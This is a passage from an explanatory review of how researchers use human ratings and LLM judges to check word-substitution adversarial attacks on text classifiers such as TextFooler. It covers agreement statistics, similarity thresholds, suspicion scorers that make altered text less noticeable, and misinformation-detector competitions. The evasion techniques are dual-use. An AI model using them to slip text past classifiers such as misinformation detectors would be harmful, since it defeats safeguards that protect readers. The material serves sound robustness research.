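LanguageTool's figure covers any error in the altered text, including those the original reviewer made, whereas people were counting only new errors. That should have made LanguageTool's figure the higher of the two, so it is more striking that it was lower. The survey's figure for errors of any kind, 38.9%, would be a closer comparison, but its answers may have been switched. If they were, people considered only 38.9% of the texts grammatical, and the gap is even wider.

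People may also have used "grammar" loosely. "Gargantuan character interaction" breaks no grammatical rule, but someone who thinks it sounds wrong might well report an error. The survey can't show how much of the gap comes from this and how much from real errors that LanguageTool missed.

Chiang and Lee avoided the problem by creating the errors themselves. They took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to incorrect forms. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item. It found none in an item that now began "IBM to hires even more new workers".

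Some attacks use LanguageTool, a grammar checker, as a constraint. The stricter version of TextFooler combines it with high similarity thresholds, which favor other forms of the same word. As a result, the attack changed "world oil market" to "world oil marketed" in one story. Chiang and Lee conclude that such examples expose a weakness in LanguageTool as well as in the classifier.

Readability formulas also miss differences that people notice. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) had workers compare customer reviews with versions altered by TextFooler and rate them from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). Reviews in which the attack had changed a name, such as "china" to "porcelain" in a sentence about imports, averaged 3.12. Those with a wrong word form averaged 2.84, close to the overall average of 2.82. The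 Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends on the length of words and sentences, fell by about five points in both groups.

### How well people agree with one another

A program can't closely match human ratings when the raters disagree with each other. Tonni and colleagues collected three ratings for each of 300 of the customer reviews and 63 film reviews. All three workers gave the same score to only 7% of the customer reviews and 14% of the film reviews.

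Some of that agreement is luck. If workers had scored at random, using the five options in the same proportions as they actually did, they would have been unanimous on about 8% of the customer reviews and 4% of the film reviews. Counting near misses gives a similar result. For customer reviews, the highest and lowest of the three scores were 1.85 points apart on average, compared with about 1.7 for random scores. For film reviews, the gap was also about 1.85, compared with 2.3 for random scores.

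The workers agreed somewhat about the film reviews but showed no sign of agreeing about the customer reviews. The 300 reviews were not typical, because a third of them had a changed name, and people disagreed more about those. For the rest, the average gap was 1.69, which is still no better than chance. A program that predicted one worker's score for these reviews would be unlikely to predict another's.

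The question may partly explain the disagreement. "Close" is as vague as "similar", so one worker might judge the wording while another judges the meaning. People agree more when asked whether two texts mean the same thing.

### Language models as judges

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests attacks meant to make language models hallucinate without changing the meaning of the input. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether the altered inputs were equivalent to the originals. Two people then judged 150 of the same examples by the same rules.

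The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

The model's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.634. On these examples, the model agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with one another. If two judges each accept half of the texts, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.68 means that they agree on 84%.

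That is a good result for the model, better than any similarity score has achieved here. But the 150 examples came from several attacks, datasets and target models, so there were few of each kind. Agreement across the whole sample could also hide poor judgment on a small group of difficult cases, such as texts in which one plausible word reverses the meaning.

*LBA* uses GPT-4o to judge its own attack and four others, and describes this as a more accurate and objective evaluation. One of GPT-4o's scores is meant to show whether an attack succeeded by changing the meaning. On film reviews, LBA got 66.20%, the attack Texthoaxer got 66.11%, and the others got between 60% and 66%. LBA's lead of 0.09 points wouldn't be meaningful even if GPT-4o judged every text perfectly. Its lead in fluency is larger, at 38.0% against 34.5% for Texthoaxer.

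GPT-4o labeled 91.5% of the original film reviews correctly. This shows that it can do the task on normal text, but not that it can do it on altered text, since the victim classifiers also do well on normal text and can still be fooled by altered text.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test of whether a model agrees with people well enough to replace them. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one person and compares how often that person and the model each agree with the remaining people.

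Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara decide whether 50 altered reviews kept their original label, and a model does the same. The test first sets Ann aside. For each review, it counts how many of the other two people agree with the model and how many agree with Ann. The model's advantage probability is the fraction of reviews on which at least as many agree with the model as with Ann. Ann's is the fraction on which at least as many agree with her as with the model, so ties count for both.

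When Ann, two other people and the model answer a yes-or-no question, the model is ahead of Ann if she is the only one to give her answer, and she is ahead if the model is the only one to give its answer. Otherwise, they tie.

In this invented example, the model is alone on five of the 50 reviews.

| Person set aside | Reviews on which that person is alone | Model's advantage probability | Person's advantage probability | p-value | Does the model win? |
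|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.003 | Yes |
| Ben | 6 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.007 | Yes |
| Cara | 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | No |

The p-values come from a test that gives the model an allowance, ε, because it is cheaper than a person. The model wins if its probability is significantly higher than the person's minus ε. The usual allowance for skilled annotators is 0.15. To calculate the p-value for Ann, give each review a value d of +1 if she is ahead, −1 if the model is ahead and 0 for a tie. The average of d is (5 − 8)/50 = −0.06 and its standard deviation is 0.51, so:

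t = (−0.06 − 0.15) / (0.51 / √50) = −2.9

A result this low would be very unlikely if the model were worse than Ann by the full allowance. After a correction for running three tests at once, the model still beats Ann and Ben. It passes overall because it beats at least half of the annotators.

Without the allowance (ε = 0), the model wouldn't have beaten any annotator, even Ann. Passing the test therefore means that the model is probably not much worse than a typical annotator, but it doesn't show that the model is as good or better.

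*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) reports similar results from using the test to check two models that judged descriptions of neurons in a language model. Three graduate students labeled 50 items for each task, and the allowance was 0.15. One model had an average advantage probability of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the students, and beat two of the three students. The other model beat all three.

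The basic test has a serious weakness for validity checks, because it can favor a program that accepts every review. Suppose that three people judge 50 reviews. All three reject the same four, each is alone in rejecting another four, and all accept the remaining 34. The program would also be alone on four reviews, the ones that all three people rejected. By the calculation above, it would still beat each person (p = 0.006 each time). Calderon and colleagues provide a modified version of the test for data in which one label is much more common. Checks of attacks such as TextFooler would need something similar, because most of the texts from these attacks keep their label.

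*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that would catch this program. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and compares agreement between the mixed and all-human groups. It repeats this many times with resampled items. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions.

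The test uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement. In the example with the program that accepts everything, alpha is about 0.41 among the three people and 0.17 in the mixed groups. Disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, rises from 0.59 to 0.83, an increase of about 41%, so the program clearly fails the test.

The newer test also doesn't require the same people to label every item, so it suits surveys of altered text, where workers often judge only a few texts each. Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues both collected enough answers per item to test a judge model this way.

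Omar and colleagues tried 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best of five prompting methods for each model. Picking the best of five makes a lucky pass more likely, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for someone with only one prompt. Success depended mainly on the task, so a model's record on other tasks is a poor reason to trust it with adversarial texts. Omar and colleagues also advise against using the test when agreement among people is below 0.2, which probably rules it out for the ratings of how close customer reviews were to their originals.

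### Whether the judge shares the victim's blind spots

The substitutions that fool the victim classifier might also fool a judge model. Suppose an attack replaces words in a positive review, and the victim labels the result negative while people still read it as positive. If the judge also labels it negative, the researcher will conclude that the attack changed the correct label and will discard a real example of the victim's error.

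A judge that shares the classifier's mistakes could distort the results considerably. Suppose people would keep the original label for 60 of 100 altered texts. A judge that is wrong about a random 10% of texts would accept 54 of those 60 and four of the other 40, for a total of 58, which is close to the truth. A judge that repeats the classifier's mistake on 20 of the 60, and is right about everything else, would accept only 40, which would make the classifier seem much more reliable than it is.

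A judge can also make the opposite error by missing one word that was replaced with its opposite in an otherwise similar sentence. It would then accept invalid texts and make the attack look better than it is. The two kinds of error can cancel out, so a plausible total isn't evidence that the judge is reliable.

A language model used as a judge may make some of the same mistakes as the classifier under attack. Texts made to fool one classifier sometimes fool others, and the classifier built on Llama 3 was no safer from word substitution than older ones. But the attack on it searched for words that would fool that particular classifier. A judge that plays no part in the search is given texts chosen to fool a different model, which should be easier to classify correctly.

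*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) provides evidence from a related field. A minimal-pair benchmark tests whether a language model can pick the acceptable sentence from two nearly identical ones. People sometimes check the pairs before they are used, but when a language model does the checking, the benchmark becomes easier for language models, as the title states. This is probably because the checking model removes pairs that confuse it, and those pairs also confuse the models being tested. A model that judges adversarial texts could likewise remove the ones that would fool many models.

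The paper also looks separately at pairs whose labels people reject, because a judge can agree with people on most pairs and still miss most of the bad ones. The earlier studies it reviews reached different conclusions about how well language models judge grammar. One found low accuracy and a tendency to answer "yes". Another gave models the same sentences with prompts closer to the instructions people had received, and the models matched the intended labels better than people did.

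The evidence against shared blind spots is more limited. In the study of hallucinations, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was both a judge and one of the models under attack, so the researchers checked whether it judged its own answers differently. It agreed with people about as much on its own answers as on those of GPT-5 nano. But the check covered only its judgments of hallucinations, so it doesn't show whether an altered input that misled the model as a target would also mislead it as a judge of whether the meaning had changed.

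A direct test would compare two groups of altered texts with the same number of swaps, one that fooled the victim and one that didn't. People would label all the texts, and the researchers would keep only those that still had their original label. If the judge made more mistakes on the group that had fooled the victim, the two models would probably share a weakness. Repeating the test with judges from different developers would show whether they all had the same weakness.

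## Putting human judgment inside an attack

Having people rate every candidate would make an attack very expensive. In tests by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler needed an average of 77 queries for a one-sentence film review, about 20 of them to rank the words. If ten workers rated each of the other 57 or so altered texts, at the $0.06 per rating that they paid, one review would cost about $34. Researchers can spend much less by collecting ratings beforehand and using them to set the attack's constraints. They can also train a program to predict ratings during the attack, or have people reject bad texts at the end.

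### Setting thresholds from ratings

TFAdjusted, which changed "film" to "films" in the review of the Philip Glass soundtrack, is a stricter version of TextFooler. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but used people's ratings to set how similar a replacement had to be.

Morris and colleagues set the word threshold first. Workers rated whether replacing one word in a pair with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on these ratings, the researchers raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. They then ran the attack with five sentence thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99, and ten workers rated each of 100 altered texts per threshold. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning. This threshold isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's, because Morris and colleagues also switched to a different sentence encoder, one trained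 on people's similarity ratings. Finally, they added LanguageTool to block grammar errors.

| Texts | Meaning rating (1 to 5), TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| IMDb reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
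| SNLI sentence pairs | Not rated | Not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | Not rated | Not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The ratings rose to about 4 ("agree"), but most of the attacks stopped working. Workers could tell the remaining altered film reviews from originals 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%.

A better search would have found few additional successful attacks. When Morris and colleagues combined the new constraints with the genetic attack's search, the success rate on short film reviews rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, even though queries per review increased from 27 to more than 4,400.

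They also removed the constraints one at a time to see which mattered most. The table gives the attack success rate in each case. (For MNLI with all the constraints, the paper reports 14.8% in one place and 14.3% in another.)

| Constraints | Short film reviews | IMDb | Yelp | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| No grammar check | 11.6% | 15.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
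| No sentence threshold | 28.7% | 45.0% | 22.9% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| No word threshold | 52.9% | 87.1% | 74.6% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on IMDb slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even with a sentence threshold of 0.98. Changing one word probably has little effect on the vector of a long review.

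Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds chosen this way also discard substitutions that people accept. An average rating of 4 at a given similarity doesn't mean that every substitution below that similarity is bad, and their own workers accepted some with much lower similarity. One example from Morris and colleagues may be such a case. TextFooler fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would probably accept, but TFAdjusted found no successful attack on that review.

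Hauser and colleagues tried milder thresholds and closed a loophole in TextFooler. TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so the text can drift a little further from the original with every swap.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
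| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, compared with the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, compared with the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, compared with the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Closing the loophole cut the success rate on news by more than two-thirds, with both thresholds unchanged. But Hauser and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the texts these settings produced, so we don't know which row best balances rejecting good swaps against accepting bad ones.

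The acceptable amount of change also depends on the task. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which introduced a way of scoring attacks on misinformation classifiers, recommends an annotation study to find that amount for each task.

Stricter thresholds may also make adversarial texts better training data. From the same 9,595 film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted only 825. When Morris and colleagues added each set to BERT's training data, TextFooler's examples lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack.

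### Steering the search with predicted suspicion

Requiring an altered text to stay similar to its original does little to stop it from looking odd. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024) compared workers' suspicion ratings with eleven measures of how closely an altered text matches its original. The strongest correlation was only −0.14, so they trained a program to predict suspicion directly.

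Their dataset contains 3,015 one-sentence film reviews, a fifth of them unaltered and the rest altered by four attacks. Workers saw each sentence alone and rated it from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The average rating was 2.05 for the originals, 2.23 for the genetic attack, 2.24 for TextFooler, 2.55 for an attack that introduces misspellings and 2.68 for BAE.

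All these averages are on the "human" side of the scale. The workers knew that some sentences were altered, but not that four-fifths were. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told workers that most of the sentences were altered, and the overall average rose from 2.35 to 2.60. The gap between altered and original sentences shrank from 0.37 to 0.22, so the warning seems to have made workers more suspicious of the sentences in general without helping them find the altered ones.

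Three workers rated each of 315 sentences, and all three agreed on only 43. The highest and lowest ratings for a sentence were 1.8 points apart on average. Ratings drawn at random in the same overall proportions would have been about 2.1 points apart, so people agree only slightly about what looks suspicious.

The scorer averages two predictions, one from BERT, which reads the sentence, and one from a model that uses 322 numerical features, including the number of grammar errors and a suspicion rating from GPT-4. GPT-4's ratings were sometimes odd. For example, it gave one unaltered review a 4 because of the phrase "yawning with admiration", which the reviewer meant as a joke.

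The scorer's predictions for the 315 sentences correlated at 0.515 with the workers' median ratings, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. The correlation was 0.37 for TextFooler's sentences and only 0.15 for BAE's. The workers disagreed so much that no scorer could have predicted their ratings very well, but this one also had information that readers lack, such as the share of words the attack had changed.

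Tonni and colleagues then added the scorer to TextFooler as another constraint, rejecting any candidate with a predicted suspicion above 2.5. The modified attack produced less suspicious versions of 42 of the 61 TextFooler sentences that had originally scored above that limit, and the researchers selected 23 of these for a survey. Five workers compared each pair of altered versions and chose the one that seemed more likely to be human-written. Most preferred the modified attack's version in 18 of the 23 pairs, a result unlikely by chance (p = 0.01). When other workers rated the sentences one at a time, average suspicion was 2.26 for the modified attack and 2.61 for TextFooler.

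In one example, TextFooler turned "artificial suspense" into "synthetic awaited", while the modified attack produced "synthetic suspense", which all five workers preferred. The test covered only sentences that the scorer had marked as especially suspicious, so the gain on a typical TextFooler sentence would probably be smaller. The workers were also not asked whether the new versions kept the original meaning or sentiment.

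### Searching for the scorer's mistakes

An attack that searches for texts with low predicted suspicion will also find texts whose suspicion the scorer underestimates. Tonni and colleagues report a typical error of about 1.1 points on the five-point scale. Suppose an altered review's true score is 3.5. If the scorer's errors follow a bell curve with that spread, it will rate the review below 2.5, low enough to pass, about 19% of the time. With 20 equally suspicious candidates and independent errors, there is a 98% chance that at least one would pass.

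The real risk is lower because candidates for the same review share most of their words, so the scorer will tend to make similar errors on them. Some of the 1.1 points also comes from disagreement among the workers. But the experiment does show signs of the problem. Tonni and colleagues considered it implausible that an altered sentence would look much more human than the original, so they excluded the 19 of 42 sentences whose predicted suspicion had fallen more than 0.2 below the original's.

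The filter didn't catch every mistake. In a sentence about Jackie Chan's films, TextFooler replaced "boring" with "uninspiring", while the modified attack produced the ungrammatical "make chan's action sequences tedium". The scorer rated this version less suspicious than the original, but workers narrowly preferred TextFooler's version.

The best protection is to have new readers judge the finished texts, as Tonni and colleagues did. Researchers could also add the texts that readers reject to the scorer's training data and repeat the attack. Checking the texts with a second scorer not used in the search would take little effort and could reveal problems, but if both scorers were trained on the same ratings, they might make the same mistakes.

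### Filtering the finished texts

Researchers can also ask people to judge only the texts that have already fooled the classifier. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this to build *Adversarial GLUE*, a test set for language models. They used 14 kinds of attack or hand-written test on five tasks, including film-review sentiment and textual entailment, and filtered the automatic attacks' output in two stages.

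A program first removed texts that fooled only one of three classifiers and texts in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Five workers then labeled each remaining text. To qualify, a worker had to label at least 17 of 20 practice examples correctly. Wang and colleagues kept a text only if at least four of the five workers gave it the same label as the original.

| Texts altered by TextFooler | Attack success before filtering | After filtering |
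|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews (SST-2) | 95.4% | 9.0% |
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 75.7% | 8.1% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 67.0% | 2.9% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| Textual entailment (MNLI) | 61.5% | 1.6% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of adversarial examples either change the meaning or mislead people. That figure includes the 60% to 80% that the program discarded before any worker saw them. Workers rejected 30% to 40% of the rest because they disagreed about the label, and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed. They therefore accepted roughly 30% to 50% of the texts they read.

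Even that figure doesn't describe a typical attack. Requiring a text to fool three classifiers favors texts that expose a weakness they share, but also texts whose correct label has changed. The limit on changed words has the opposite effect because it removes the most heavily altered texts.

The four-vote rule also rejects some good texts. If each of the five workers labels 85% of ordinary texts correctly and their mistakes are independent, fewer than four will be right on about 16% of those texts, and the rule will reject them. Running unaltered texts through the same filter would have shown how often this happened.

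The examples that passed were still hard for classifiers that Wang and colleagues hadn't attacked. One of these, ELECTRA, averaged 93.2 out of 100 on the original GLUE benchmark but got an average of only 43.1% of the surviving TextFooler examples right across the five tasks. Most workers agreed on the correct labels for these examples, so the examples are good evidence of errors that several classifiers share.

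### When people reverse the ranking

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which six teams attacked misinformation classifiers and people checked the automatic scores. A text's automatic score was zero if the classifier's prediction stayed the same. Otherwise, it was the product of two similarity scores, one for meaning and one for spelling.

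For the manual check, the organizers chose 100 successful attacks from each team, all from the fact-checking task and against the classifier trained to resist attacks. One participant and one organizer judged each pair of texts, with the differences highlighted, and a third person settled disagreements. The first two judges agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52.

The automatic scores below are for that same task and classifier. Fazla and colleagues competed as TextTrojaners.

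| Team | Main method | Combined automatic score | Automatic meaning score | Meaning preserved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | Replacing and deleting words | 0.82 | 0.84 | 7% |
| OpenFact | Replacing words | 0.80 | 0.82 | 11% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters, splitting words | 0.71 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | Replacing words | 0.66 | 0.68 | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters, replacing words | 0.51 | 0.78 | 96% |
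| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.44 | 0.89 | 99% |

The human ranking is almost the reverse of the automatic one, partly because the combined score also rises when an attack changes more predictions. But the meaning score alone also disagrees with human judgment. It ranked TextTrojaners above MMU_NLP, although people found that MMU_NLP preserved the meaning almost every time and TextTrojaners almost never did.

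Fact-checking is an especially hard test for attacks that replace words because, as Przybyła and colleagues note, changing a year from 1990 to 1991 can alter a claim. The same attacks would probably have done better on film reviews. SINAI's method replaces letters with similar-looking characters, such as "l" with "1". This leaves every word recognizable, so we can infer little about synonym substitution from its 99% result.

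*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) cites this mismatch as its reason for using human annotators. The annotators saw an original text with two altered versions in random order, one from the paper's attack and one from another method. They chose which version better preserved the meaning and which sounded more natural. A direct comparison avoids the problem of annotators using a rating scale differently. But it can't show how many texts are acceptable, because annotators have to choose a winner even when both versions are bad.

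### The valid success rate

An attack that rarely fools the classifier can still have a high acceptance rate, and one that always fools it can do so by ruining the text. The valid success rate takes account of both:

valid success rate = attack success rate × share of successful texts that people accept

The experiment with human attackers in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* provides both numbers for five attackers.

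| Attacker | Attack success rate | Share that kept the sentiment | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| PSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |

Human attackers had a higher attack success rate than BAE or the genetic attack, but they ranked last when only texts that kept their original sentiment were counted.

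The criterion here is sentiment alone, so TextFooler's 92% includes the review in which "dullest" became "neatest". The figures also exclude texts whose average rating was exactly neutral. The whole study had 80 of these, about 7% of the texts that readers rated. If the same share of TextFooler's successful texts were neutral and counted as failures, its valid success rate would be about 86%.

A stricter criterion can greatly reduce the rate, as it does for TextFooler. The last row uses Hauser and colleagues' rough estimate that 4% of TextFooler's altered texts contain only acceptable swaps. The true figure may be several times higher.

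| Source and texts | What counts as valid | Attack success rate | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues, IMDb reviews | Average sentiment rating matches the label | 99.4% | 92% |
| Wang and colleagues, one-sentence film reviews | Four of five workers give the original label, and the text passes the automatic filters | 95.4% | 9% |
| Hauser and colleagues, Yelp reviews | Workers accept every swap | 90.5% | About 4% |

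The texts and classifiers also differ, so the criterion doesn't account for the whole gap. Still, a valid success rate means little unless researchers report exactly what they asked people and how many votes a text needed to count as valid.

The measure can also change which attack looks best. In the fact-checking competition, SINAI changed the classifier's prediction for 50% of the texts and MMU_NLP for 68%, while the other four teams changed it for nearly all of them. Multiplying each team's rate by the share of its texts that preserved the meaning puts MMU_NLP first with 65%, followed by TurQUaz with 62% and SINAI with about 50%. OpenFact, which won the competition overall, drops to 11%.

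### A study of word choice and replacement

None of these methods shows whether people would consider the chosen words relevant. A single study could test both this and the quality of the replacements. Suppose researchers start with 400 short reviews, drawn at random from those the classifier labels correctly.

Before anyone runs an attack, five people label each review and mark every word that supports their label. They don't see the classifier's scores or colors. The researchers then make four altered versions of each review, all with the same candidate sets, constraints and number of changed words.

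| Words to replace | Replacement that most lowers the classifier's confidence | Replacement chosen at random from the candidate set |
|---|---|---|
| Words with the highest importance scores | The ordinary attack | Important words, ordinary replacements |
| Words chosen at random | Ordinary words, harmful replacements | Neither choice depends on the classifier |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of choosing important words, and comparing the columns shows the effect of choosing harmful replacements. The version with random words and random replacements shows how much automatic synonym substitution alone damages a text. If readers reject this version nearly as often as the ordinary attack, the rejections probably come more from the candidate sets than from the search.

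A new group of readers sees the altered reviews mixed with the 400 untouched ones. Each person reads only one version of any review and doesn't know whether it has been altered. They choose between "positive", "negative", "mixed" and "can't tell", then rate how suspicious the text looks. The "mixed" and "can't tell" options keep gibberish from counting as a reversal of sentiment.

A third group sees each altered review beside the original, with the changes highlighted, and rates whether they preserve the meaning. This group has to be separate because anyone who has seen the original can no longer judge the altered version on its own. It should also rate some synonyms chosen by careful writers, which would show how high a good replacement can score.

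To measure relevance, the researchers calculate the share of the attack's chosen words that people had marked as evidence. If people marked 20% of all the words eligible for replacement and 35% of those the attack chose, the attack favored relevant words, but people had not marked about two-thirds of its choices. The share for randomly chosen words should be near 20%, which provides a check on the method.

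If readers judged only the texts that fooled the classifier, the four versions would be hard to compare, because each would succeed on a different set of reviews. Readers should therefore judge every text, including those that failed to fool the classifier. The researchers can then calculate a valid success rate from the successful texts, with separate figures for label and meaning. They should also report how well readers agreed on each question, since an average suspicion rating means little if three readers give the same sentence a 1, a 3 and a 5.

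### How many texts, and what they cost

The size of the sample determines how far the results can be trusted. If people accept a share p of n randomly chosen texts, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 80% acceptance, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for 100 texts and 4 points for 400, so halving it takes four times as many texts. Comparing two attacks requires even more texts. If each attack has 100 texts and around 80% acceptance, the difference between them has a margin of about 11 points, which is larger than many of the differences in attack papers.

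With five readers for each text and question, the proposed study needs 20,000 readings: 2,000 for marking words, 10,000 for label and suspicion, and 8,000 for meaning. Tonni and colleagues paid $0.13 per sentence, and at that rate the readings would cost $2,600. They expected each sentence to take a minute, so readers would earn $7.80 an hour. Paying $15 an hour at the same pace would raise the cost to $5,000.

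Using fewer readers per text saves money without shrinking the sample of texts. Tonni and colleagues collected a single rating for 2,700 of their sentences and three for the other 315, which was enough to measure agreement. A single rating doesn't reliably show whether a particular text is valid, but an average over hundreds of texts can still be accurate. Researchers who want to publish individual texts as proven classifier errors need several readers for each one.
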